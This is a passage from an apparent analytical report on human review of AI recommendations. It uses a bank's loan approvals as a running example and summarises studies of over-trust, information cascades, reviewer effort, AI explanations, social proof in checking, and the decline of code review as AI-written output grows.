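Over-trust does less damage here because a person who relies heavily on her own AI is less likely to copy the people before her. Her vote then reflects a signal that the others haven't seen. Cascades can still form if people give their separate signals too little weight, so the group may not use all the available information.

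In a sealed ballot, too, if each of the five officers follows a different strong AI and the AIs' errors are independent, the majority is right 97.3% of the time instead of 85%. But Kim and colleagues found that real models often fail on the same cases. Suppose each of the five AIs repeats the answer of a common source 71% of the time and otherwise answers independently, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.5. Nearly all the benefit is then lost, because the majority is right only 86.5% of the time.

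### At final approval

The reviewer who signs last can stop any loan, but he also sees the most misleading evidence. He sees the AI's recommendation and approvals from five officers. If all five followed the AI, he may count the same signal six times.

Lu and colleagues recommend showing observers where agreement came from, so that they can tell independent judgements from repeated responses to one AI. For the bank, this would mean recording what each officer thought before seeing the recommendation. If an officer wrote only "agrees with AI", the reviewer would know not to count the vote, but would not know what the officer saw in the file.

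Even a reviewer who counts correctly may have no good reason to object. Suppose he is right 80% of the time, better than any of the officers, and reads the file as bad after the strong AI has recommended approval. He knows nothing else about the case, and the five votes only repeat the recommendation. Bayesian reasoning weights each piece of evidence by its reliability, so in log-odds the AI's approval counts for +1.73 and his own reading for −1.39. The total is 0.35, which means a 59% chance that the firm is sound, so he has no reason to overrule the AI if both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

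If he overruled the AI every time they disagreed, he would catch 80% of its wrong recommendations, more than the careful gatekeeper would. But in 1,000 files he would correct 120 wrong recommendations and reverse 170 correct ones, so the bank's accuracy would fall from 85% to 80%.

He can do more good by sending those 290 files back. If the officers then vote by sealed ballot on their own readings, the bank is right 92.3% of the time. It would get the same result if he reviewed the recommendations before the officers saw them and withheld the ones he disagreed with. Sending files back at final approval, however, depends on the five officers rereading each file without being influenced by their earlier votes to approve the loan. If they defend those votes, sending the file back only delays the decision.

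A single honest note from an officer could also change his decision. If he learns that one of them privately read the file as bad, the total becomes 1.73 − 1.39 − 0.85 = −0.50, so the firm is more likely to be unsound than sound. Like the officers, he should overrule the AI when the file itself makes him more than 85% sure that the AI is wrong.

### How many approvals to require

Adding a final approver also changes which mistakes the bank makes. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at every level, with a polyarchy, in which any one of several decision-makers can accept it. In both, members sometimes reject good projects and sometimes accept bad ones. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

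Five independent loan officers who are each right 70% of the time show how large the difference can be.

| Approvals needed | Sound firms that get a loan | Unsound firms that get a loan |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 16.8% | 0.24% |
| At least three | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| Any one | 99.8% | 83.2% |

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a simple majority is the best of these rules. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extended the theory to committees and worked out how large they should be and how much consensus they should require, given that each extra evaluation uses resources. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, finds that a pure hierarchy or a pure polyarchy is usually not the best available design.

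If all five officers follow the strong AI's recommendation, the bank lends to 85% of sound firms and 15% of unsound ones, whether it requires one approval or five. In that case, a manager who responds to a bad loan by requiring more approvals slows lending without making it more cautious. The extra readings also cost as much as before, although they no longer affect the decision.

Requiring a second approval makes the bank more cautious if the second approver uses independent judgement. Suppose the reviewer who is right 80% of the time overturns every AI approval he disagrees with and leaves the AI's rejections alone. The bank then lends to 3% of unsound firms instead of 15%, but also to 68% of sound firms instead of 85%.

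That is a bad exchange if a default costs the bank only as much as the profit it misses by turning away a sound firm. But a default may cost much more, and the reviewer's refusals become worthwhile once it costs more than about 1.4 times as much. In that case he should refuse the loan even though the firm is more likely to be sound than not. He is applying a stricter standard to loans than the AI's yes-or-no recommendation does, without claiming to know better than the AI.

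### What bankers did to an AI's advice

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large German savings bank in which human advisers had the final say over an AI's advice, and examines how customers responded. The researchers first trained a neural network on about a million past loans from an online lending platform to predict whether borrowers would default. It was right for 73% of loans not used in training.

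In September 2021, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans and recommended whether a customer should invest in them. They made one set of recommendations alone and another after seeing the AI's rating of each loan's risk. The researchers withheld the AI's advice on whether to invest because they wanted the bankers to think about the rating instead of just accepting a yes or no. The bankers earned money for correct recommendations.

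The bankers' recommendations matched the AI's 58.5% of the time before they saw the rating and 70.4% of the time afterwards. They still departed from the AI on about three loans in ten, but this did not improve the advice. Their final recommendations were right about 3 percentage points less often than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so their departures must have introduced roughly as many errors as they corrected.

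The ten loans that Yang and colleagues later showed to customers illustrate this. For each loan, the researchers used the recommendation that most bankers had given after seeing the AI's rating. The bankers' recommendation differed from the AI's on two loans. They correctly advised investing in one that the AI had advised against, and wrongly advised against another, which the borrower repaid. They therefore corrected one of the AI's three errors and reversed one of its seven correct recommendations, so the bankers and the AI were each right on seven loans. The bankers rated another loan as considerably riskier than the AI did but still advised customers to invest, and the borrower defaulted.

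In the second stage, Yang and colleagues recruited customers visiting two of the bank's branches and analysed the decisions of 130 of them. For each loan, customers had €100 to invest or keep, and they had a chance of receiving the real outcome of one decision. They decided first without advice and then with it. One group received the AI's advice. The other two groups received the bankers' advice, but only one of them was told that the banker had worked with an AI.

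Customers were more willing to follow advice from a banker working with an AI than from the AI alone. On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical recommendations and risk ratings, customers followed the advice 79.2% of the time with a banker and 68.3% without one. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, having a banker involved raised this rate by an estimated 15.5 percentage points. The effect was 21 points for the riskier loans and 9 points for the less risky ones, though the 9-point effect could have been due to chance.

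Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who knew that an AI had helped, so they didn't seem to be responding to the combination of human and machine. Yang and colleagues then ran an online experiment in which everyone received the same advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. After excluding some participants for failed checks or careless answers, they analysed the decisions of 87 people. People again followed the advice more often when a banker was involved, but the effect was smaller, about 7 points after adjustment.

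Participants who were unsure of their own decisions felt more secure relying on the adviser when a banker was involved, and participants who felt more secure followed the advice more often. Participants' beliefs about accuracy did not explain the effect. On average, they expected a banker working alone to be right less than 70% of the time.

Yang and colleagues report that the banker's involvement raised customers' payoffs by about 45%. This figure should be treated with caution because the analysis used logarithms, which give great weight to investments that lost everything. Across all three groups, the average potential payoff per loan was €115.15 before the advice and €110.82 after it. There is stronger evidence that customers relied more on the advice when a human was involved, although the human had not made it more accurate. Yang and colleagues warn that this extra reliance could harm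 customers if the advice were poor.

The customers decided separately, so the experiment did not test whether a gatekeeper can start or stop a cascade. But if loan officers respond similarly, a gatekeeper could increase shared mistakes even while blocking some of the AI's errors. Suppose the hasty gatekeeper's approval raises r, the chance that an officer follows the strong AI instead of judging alone, from 0.6 to 0.75. All five officers would then be wrong together on 5.2% of files, compared with 2.9% without a gatekeeper. The majority would be right 86.2% of the time instead of 85.8%, so a bank that tracked only its overall accuracy would see a slight improvement.

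## How over-trust weakens the gatekeeper

A hasty gatekeeper may be as skilled as a careful one but trust the AI more. To block a wrong recommendation, a gatekeeper must see the AI's answer, form an expectation about whether it is right, decide how hard to look, search the file, and then decide to object.

His catch rate is the product of the last three steps. The careful gatekeeper could reach his 60% by looking properly at 90% of the wrong recommendations, finding the mistake in 80% of those, and objecting to five out of six of the mistakes he finds (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.83 = 0.60). If trust in the AI made each of these a fifth less likely, his catch rate would fall to 31%. He would seem only slightly less thorough at each step, but in 1,000 files with the strong AI he would stop 46 wrong recommendations instead of 90.

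Each experiment in this section is relevant to one or two of the steps. The experiments involved different people and tasks, so their results can't be multiplied together in the same way.

### Seeing the AI's answer

Employers often rely on human review when they use AI to screen job applicants. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, describes an online experiment with 528 people in the United States that tested how reviewers respond to a biased AI.

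Participants had four minutes to read five résumés for a job and choose three candidates to interview. One candidate was clearly unqualified. The other four were equally qualified, but their names and memberships suggested that two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Anyone who chose three qualified candidates therefore had to favour one group. Each participant did this for four jobs, first without an AI and then with simulated recommendations that were balanced, leaned towards one group, or favoured one group exclusively. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

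| AI recommendations | Probability that participants chose more white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Usually favour white candidates | 75% |
| Favour only white candidates | 90% |
| Usually favour the other group | 25% |
| Favour only the other group | 9% |

When the AI favoured only one group, participants sided with it about 90% of the time, and about 85% of the time for low-status jobs such as housekeeper and usher.

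The four candidates were equally qualified, so no single choice was a mistake, and the 90% figure is not the share of AI errors that reviewers accepted. Participants with no preference could follow the AI, and the discrimination is visible only across many choices. The experiment is therefore evidence that an AI's answer can settle close cases, not that people will abandon a judgement they already hold. But a reviewer who sees one borderline firm at a time could have a fair reason to sign each decision, even as the bank turns away a whole class of borrowers.

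The AI influenced even participants who rated its recommendations as poor. They were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only the other group than when they had no AI. Participants had less than a minute for each résumé, so they may have had little else to base their choices on. Wilson and colleagues chose the time limit to resemble real résumé screening, but they recruited participants from the general public, and only some had hiring experience.

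### Forming an expectation

A reviewer should expect more mistakes from an AI that has already made several. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether early mistakes have this effect on reviewers. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, though the researchers had prepared the figures themselves. Each participant saw ten tables and marked the proposed value in each as correct or incorrect. The first three values were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. Of the other seven, the same four were wrong for everyone.

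The early values did not measurably change how people judged the later ones. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants either arrived with firm beliefs about AI or considered each value afresh. Many people may also have missed the early mistakes, and so had no reason to change their expectations.

People's general attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with favourable attitudes accepted more of the wrong values. Sceptics caught more of them, though they also rejected more correct values. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, but the pattern remained after adjusting for demographics and time spent on the task.

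If the same is true of the bank's reviewer, his expectations may depend more on his opinion of AI in general than on the record of the system in front of him. A reviewer who likes AI would then expect equally few mistakes from the strong AI and the weak one.

### Deciding how hard to look

Looking for a mistake takes effort, so a reviewer who expects few mistakes has less reason to look. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an earlier study of recruiters by Dell'Acqua, models this choice. A recruiter sees an AI's score for a candidate and either accepts what it implies or makes the effort to examine the candidate personally. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, effort is measured in the same units, and an examination always reveals the truth. Examining a candidate is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that the AI is wrong is greater than the effort required.

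Suppose examining a file costs the bank's reviewer 0.2. The weak AI is wrong 40% of the time, so he examines every file and, in this model, never makes a mistake. The strong AI is wrong only 15% of the time, so he examines nothing and is wrong on 15% of files. The better AI leads to worse decisions even though the reviewer is acting sensibly, since examining its recommendations would cost him more than he gained. But the bank bears the losses from bad loans and may prefer that he examine the files anyway.

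Over-trust makes the outcome even worse. If the bank runs the weak AI but the reviewer believes it is the strong one, he examines nothing and is wrong on 40% of files.

In Dell'Acqua's model, the AI gives each candidate a graded score, so the recruiter examines only those with middling scores. As the AI becomes more precise, fewer scores fall in the middle. Decisions are perfectly accurate with a perfect AI, and also with a useless one because the recruiter examines everyone, but they are less accurate in between.

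Dell'Acqua then tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, hired through an online platform at their usual rates. Each one decided which of 44 applicants to interview, judging only their mathematical ability. The applications came from survey data that included each applicant's mathematics test results, so there was a correct answer for each. Some recruiters worked alone, and others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. They knew how accurate their AI was, received feedback on the first 12 applications and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

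Recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI made more accurate decisions than those with the 85%-accurate AI. They spent longer on the applications, put in more effort and were less likely to follow the AI automatically. Dell'Acqua could measure effort because recruiters had to click to reveal each part of an application. These effects came mainly from experienced recruiters. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, so a mistaken belief about its accuracy can't easily explain the result. The study is better evidence that a good AI reduces effort than that people over-trust it.

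This does not mean that the bank should install its weak AI to keep the reviewer alert. The AIs in the experiment were only 10 percentage points apart in accuracy, so extra effort could make up the difference, but the bank's are 25 points apart. A reviewer who judged every file himself and was right 80% of the time would still do worse than the strong AI alone.

Reviewers may also avoid an AI's explanations because they don't want to know what they would find. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans, using an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants overrode its profit-maximising recommendation more often. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when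 the explanations appeared purely financial, or when the borrowers' demographic details were hidden. Chan considers the behaviour consistent with wilful ignorance. If so, better information about the AI's accuracy would not solve the problem, because reviewers' pay gives them a reason to avoid the explanations.

### Searching for a mistake

Even a reviewer who opens the file may not find the mistake. In the emissions experiment, participants caught 82% of values with errors such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of values that broke the rules about which figures to count, although those rules appeared on every screen. A bank that tests its reviewer with typing errors could therefore greatly overestimate how many errors of judgement he catches.

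Participants spent about as long on wrong values (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds). They might have searched longer if they had sensed that something was wrong.

An AI that explains its recommendation can make a search easier, but it can also direct the reviewer's attention to the explanation instead of the file. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on this that produced 3,002 screening decisions. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 non-expert screeners assessed 48 entries to a 2024 competition on global health equity, run with MIT Solve. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw only its recommendation, and some also saw a written rationale.

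Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. Evaluators who saw the AI's rationale followed it more often than those who saw only its recommendation, but their decisions were no better. Because each decision was yes or no, the extra agreement must have worsened about as many decisions as it improved. Lane and colleagues found that people agreed with the AI more when its rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. They also found signs that rationales may lead evaluators to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

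Press reports on the research describe more directly how explanations affect people's response to wrong advice. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, a summary of a Computerworld article, reports that evaluators were more inclined to defer to an incorrect AI decision when the AI explained itself. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that explanations can suppress "productive overrides", in which a person identifies a flawed recommendation. In these accounts, a "wrong" recommendation is one that independent experts disagreed with, not one that later events disproved.

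The bank's AI might give rising sales and low debt as its reasons for an approval. A reviewer who checks whether those reasons fit together will probably conclude that they do, but he has to open the accounts to discover that the firm has counted the same invoices twice.

### Deciding whether to object

Over-trust can lead a reviewer to sign even after he has read the whole file and judged the firm unsound. If he is right 80% of the time and mistakes the weak AI for the strong one, he will think the firm is probably sound after the AI approves it, when the true chance is only 27%.

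*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) came close to isolating this step. The researchers showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. A list stated which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers hardly had to search. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh, while others saw work with only one, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI.

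When the original mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave a new mark that was on average 1.38 points away from the fair one. The average was 1.58 points for teachers who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label added 0.30 points to the error, or 22% of the 1.38-point average under the human label.

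When the mark was too lenient, the remaining error was 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the label on lenient marks. But in a combined analysis of all the teachers, the label's effect depended on whether the mark was harsh or lenient.

The AI label accounted for only a small part of the problem. A teacher who left the harsh mark unchanged would have been 3 points out, and even with a colleague's mark, the remaining error was nearly half that size. The teachers seem to have been reluctant to move far from the mark they were given, whoever had given it, even though they were working teachers with a list of the correct answers in front of them.

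It is less clear why the label mattered only for harsh marks. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests in Monash University's *AI blind spot* that people interpret strictness as competence. The paper's analysis attributes about 73% of the label's effect to beliefs about the marker's ability. But the teachers answered the questions about ability after choosing their marks, so some may have been justifying those choices. On average, they also rated the human marker as more able than the AI, for both harsh and lenient marks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it was more competent.

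The effect was larger among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the estimates overlap. Even so, a bank has reason to doubt that its most technically confident employee will be its best reviewer.

For a lender, the nearest equivalent of a harsh mark is a recommendation to decline. This experiment did not test whether reviewers are also more reluctant to correct an AI's harsh decisions about loans. If they are, the bank may never notice, because it learns the outcomes only of the loans it makes.

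The effort of objecting also affects how often people object. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues required half of the participants to type the correct value whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. They were right slightly more often, 68% of the time compared with 66%, though this difference disappeared after adjusting for other factors. A reviewer who can approve a loan with one click but has to write a page to refuse it faces a similar choice, with a larger difference in effort.

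Half of the participants could earn an extra £0.75 by finishing in the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the rest. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already trying their best at a difficult task.

### Rejecting correct advice

Reviewers can also trust an AI too little. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes an experiment in which human fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI alone. They could have matched it by accepting its estimates, so they must have rejected good advice.

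Checking more carefully does not always prevent this. One of the correct values in the emissions experiment looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, and only 21% of participants accepted it. In Dell'Acqua's study, experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a very accurate AI. Relying on their own judgement helped them when the AI was weaker but harmed their results when it was perfect.

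Dell'Acqua's model also appears to show that distrusting an AI can only improve decisions. That follows from its assumption that an examination always reveals the truth. But a reviewer who misjudges a file can turn a correct recommendation into a mistake.

Distrust does more harm when the AI is right more often. Sceptics did well in the emissions experiment partly because four of the seven values that counted were wrong. Suppose a reviewer becomes more suspicious, so that his catch rate and false-rejection rate both rise by 10 percentage points, and the bank reverses every recommendation he rejects. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases.

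| Source of the recommendations | Extra mistakes corrected | Extra mistakes introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions experiment (57% wrong) | 57 | 43 |
| Weak AI (40% wrong) | 40 | 60 |
| Strong AI (15% wrong) | 15 | 85 |

The same increase in suspicion improves decisions in the experiment and makes them worse at the bank, even with the weak AI. With the strong AI, the catch rate has to rise by almost six points for every point the false-rejection rate rises to break even. Warning the reviewer that AI makes mistakes is therefore a poor remedy for over-trust if it only makes him object more often. His objection rate has to rise more for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, by enough to offset how much rarer the wrong ones are.

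### Why agreement rates can't reveal over-trust

A bank can most easily measure how often its reviewer agrees with the AI. The careful gatekeeper passes 82.5% of the strong AI's recommendations. A reviewer who never opened a file and rejected 17.5% of recommendations at random would have the same agreement rate. A manager who saw only that rate could not tell the two reviewers apart, even though the careful gatekeeper would block 90 wrong recommendations in 1,000 files and the random reviewer only about 26.

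It makes sense for a reviewer who is right 80% of the time to agree with the strong AI on every file if he has only his own reading to go on. But if he mistakes the weak AI for a strong one and always follows it too, he will be right only 60% of the time, instead of the 80% he would get by relying on his own reading. He agrees with the AI on every file in both cases.

Agreement also doesn't show that the AI influenced anyone. A reviewer with 80% accuracy who never saw the strong AI's recommendations would agree with 71% of them if his mistakes were independent of the AI's. If he and the AI both relied on the same misleading accounts, he would also agree with many of its wrong recommendations.

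*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this kind of coincidental agreement. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. The cases were deliberately difficult. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, the doctor could see an AI assistant's suggested diagnoses. In the other 120, the assistant still produced suggestions, but the doctor never saw them.

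The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's suggestion. The study reports the rates for wrong suggestions. The rates for correct suggestions are calculated from the study's counts, assuming the AI was right in all the other consultations.

| AI's suggestion | Doctor saw it | Doctor did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (56.9%) | 19 of 47 (40.4%) |
| Correct | 73 of 89 (82.0%) | 47 of 73 (64.4%) |

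Doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same diagnosis 56.9% of the time, but doctors who could not see it still made the same mistake 40.4% of the time, presumably because the same symptoms misled them and the AI. Seeing the suggestion can therefore account only for the difference of 16.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). After adjustment, the estimated difference was 17 points (95% confidence interval −3 to +37), so the results are compatible with both no over-reliance and a great deal of it.

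Seeing the suggestions also seems to have raised agreement by about as much when the AI was right as when it was wrong. If that is more than chance, the doctors moved towards the AI's suggestions without being able to tell the good ones from the bad. They could still benefit, because the AI was right more often than not. After adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's three answers in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. This difference may overstate the assistant's benefit, because doctors without it could not look anything up, as they could in a real clinic. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

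The bank could run a similar comparison on old files whose outcomes it knows. The reviewer would decide some with the AI's recommendation in view and a random selection of the rest without it. If he agreed with the AI's mistakes much more often when he could see its recommendations, that would be evidence that he relies on it too heavily. If he made the same mistakes either way, the bank would need a reviewer who notices different things, because making this one more sceptical of the AI would not help him see what he had missed.

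## How checking declines across an organisation

Reviewers learn from their colleagues how much checking is normal. In a bank with several reviewers, the habit of signing unread files can spread even if nobody means to be careless. Reviewers who want to check everything can also run out of time as the number of files grows.

### When colleagues stop checking

In a cascade, people copy one another's decisions about a single case, but they can also copy a habit and apply it to every later case. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates how the habit of accepting an AI's answers unchecked might spread. In each of 100 rounds, 400 simulated people each face a task and can solve it alone, accept the AI's answer, or verify that answer.

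A correct answer scores 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. Someone who accepts the AI's answer expects to score what she believes the AI scores on average. Verifying the answer lets her catch some of the AI's mistakes, but the effort takes up to 0.2 off her score on the hardest tasks. People usually choose the option with the highest expected score.

People learn how good the AI is mainly by checking its answers. Those who accept an answer unchecked get weaker feedback that makes the AI look better than it is. A group that rarely checks is therefore slow to discover when its AI is poor.

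Biswas then adds social proof, so that a person's payoff from accepting a recommendation unchecked rises with the share of their contacts who did the same in the previous round. If the strength of social proof is 0.3 and all their contacts accepted unchecked, the payoff rises by 0.3, which is more than verifying the hardest task would take away. With the simulation's usual settings, this multiplies their odds of accepting rather than verifying by about 20.

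The main results are for a weak AI and hard tasks. With social proof, people verified answers 0.4% of the time, down from 29% without it, and over-reliance rose from about 0.30 to about 0.51. The over-reliance score is an average over all tasks, counting 1 for each wrong answer that someone accepts unchecked, 0.5 for each partly correct answer accepted unchecked, and 0 for everything else. It therefore measures how much error people let through, not the share of people who rely on the AI too much.

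People in the simulation could stop checking without over-trusting the AI. Average trust in a poor AI ended at 0.497 when people saw how it performed by verifying its recommendations, and at 0.534 when they didn't. This difference adds only about 0.04 to the payoff from accepting, far less than social proof can add. If real reviewers behave similarly, telling them how accurate the AI is would do little to restore checking while their colleagues keep signing unread files.

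The shape of the network made little difference. Biswas compared random networks with networks in which a few people had many contacts. In both, over-reliance was 0.30 to 0.31 without social proof and about 0.51 with it. When people learned from one another's experience of the AI, their levels of trust became more alike, but the average barely moved. For example, if two reviewers trust the AI at 0.4 and 0.8 and each moves a quarter of the way towards the other, they end up at 0.5 and 0.7, still averaging 0.6.

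In the simulation, networks mattered more when people adopted one another's opinions instead of learning from experience. If the best-connected people began with the least trust in the AI, over-reliance fell from 0.299 to 0.272. A respected sceptic might therefore encourage colleagues to check more, though the simulated effect was small.

### Sudden collapse or slow decline

Biswas also worked out when checking could collapse suddenly, using a simpler model in which people either accept unchecked or take care. Let u be the share who accept, s the strength of social proof and c the advantage of taking care when nobody else accepts unchecked. Let θ measure how strongly people respond to differences in payoff. The group settles where

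u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(su − c))).

The right-hand side gives the share who will accept next when a share u accepts now. The group can have two stable levels of checking only if, at some point, a small rise in u causes a larger rise in the share who accept next. The curve's steepest slope is θs/4, so θs must be greater than 4.

That condition is necessary, but c must also fall within a limited range. With θ = 10 and s = 0.6, the range is about 0.26 to 0.34. If c is 0.30, the same group can settle at a point where either 7% or 93% of people accept recommendations without checking them, depending on how many do so at the start. A small disturbance could then move a group from mostly checking to mostly not checking, and the group would not return to checking when the disturbance ended.

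The full simulation showed no such abrupt, irreversible tipping, even when Biswas raised θ to 30. Verification fell smoothly as social proof grew stronger, and groups ended in the same state whether they began with high or low trust in the AI. According to Biswas, differences between people and changes in the advantage of taking care smooth out the transition. If this also holds in an organisation, checking should recover once the social pressure eases, but managers may not notice a gradual decline.

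### Making checking visible or making it cheaper

Biswas compared three ways to restore checking from a baseline social proof strength of 0.3. In the table, regret is the average payoff people lose by not making the best choice for each task.

| Conditions | Answers verified | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Others' unchecked use is visible | 4% | 0.22 |
| Others' verification is also visible | 100% | 0.07 |
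| Social proof is reduced to 60% of its strength | 17% | 0.20 |
| Verification is cheaper | 12% | 0.24 |

Making verification visible worked best because seeing others check encouraged people to check too. Making verification easier led a few more people to check but did not reduce regret.

However, the comparison is uneven because visible verification could add up to 1.0 to the payoff from checking, while reducing the effort of checking could add at most 0.15. When verification was less influential, checking recovered only partly. Biswas also found that, with a weak AI and hard tasks, the effort of verification affected over-reliance more than any other factor in the sensitivity analysis. Saving reviewers time may therefore still be worthwhile for a bank.

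Biswas has not tested the model in a workplace or fitted it to workplace data. The harmful effect of social proof also follows partly from the model's assumption that people are rewarded for doing what their contacts do. An organisation could test for this effect by showing some teams how often colleagues verify the AI's answers, then comparing how often those teams and other teams check.

### More files than anyone can read

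The people in Biswas's simulation can always verify an answer, but a reviewer at the bank may not have time. Suppose he spends six hours a day reviewing, and a careful review takes 30 minutes. He can check 12 files a day, or 60 in a five-day week. With the strong AI, nine of those 60 recommendations are wrong. At a catch rate of 60%, he stops 5.4 of them and lets 3.6 through.

Suppose the officers then use AI to prepare twice as many files. If the reviewer checks 60 of the 120 carefully and signs the rest unread, the number of wrong recommendations that get past him rises 3.5-fold, from 3.6 to 12.6 a week. His catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, although he is as skilled as before and trusts the AI no more.

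If he hurries through all 120 and his catch rate drops to 10%, 16.2 wrong recommendations get through. If he refuses to hurry or to sign unread files, the backlog grows by 60 files a week. The bank can avoid these outcomes by hiring a second reviewer, but the extra wages use up some of the savings from AI.

### A company that doubled its output

Software companies have faced this problem early because AI can write code quickly. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on and approve before it is merged into the company's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026.

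In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, partly because more developers were active. The number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company increasingly used AI reviewers to cope.

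| Review of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

If these percentages and the growth in pull requests share the same baseline, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but about nine times as many went without human review. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is consistent with reviewers having time for only a few thorough reviews, but a reviewer may also approve without comment after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong.

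Over-trust in AI-written code does not easily explain the change. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to receive a human review. The AI-labelled pull requests also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The label was not randomly assigned, so the AI-written changes may have been more complicated in ways the comparison missed. Still, the results suggest that volume reduced human review of all code, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

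The target may have made matters worse because it counted merged changes and gave no credit for careful review. The software study did not test this, but Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that time pressure and productivity targets encourage people to accept AI output routinely. That article is a commentary that draws partly on his own research.

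Studies of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, give a less consistent picture:

- *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by people working with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else.
- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI coding agents received more comments on average than those from humans, although they were merged faster.
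- Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading AI projects produced more code but received fewer human review comments per line.

Comment counts are an imperfect measure of attention. Bots wrote about half of the comments at the company that He and colleagues studied, so a count that includes bots can rise while people read less. Comments per line can also fall because the code is longer or has fewer faults.

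### What steady merge and revert rates can show

The company's merge rate fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. Its revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, declined a little. At first sight, these figures suggest that the company lost nothing by reviewing less.

The merge rate is a poor measure of code quality because it also depends on how strict the reviewers are. If code gets worse and reviewers become more lenient, the merge rate can stay the same. The revert rate is more useful because developers will probably undo more changes if reviewers let more serious defects through.

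A revert rate can stay flat even if reviewers catch a smaller share of defects. Suppose 10% of changes used to contain a defect and reviewers caught 60% of those, so 4% of all changes were defective and got through. If AI reduces the share with defects to 5% but reviewers now catch only 20% of them, 4% still get through. In this invented example, review has become much weaker but customers see no difference. Automated reviewers could also keep the revert rate flat by catching defects that human reviewers miss.

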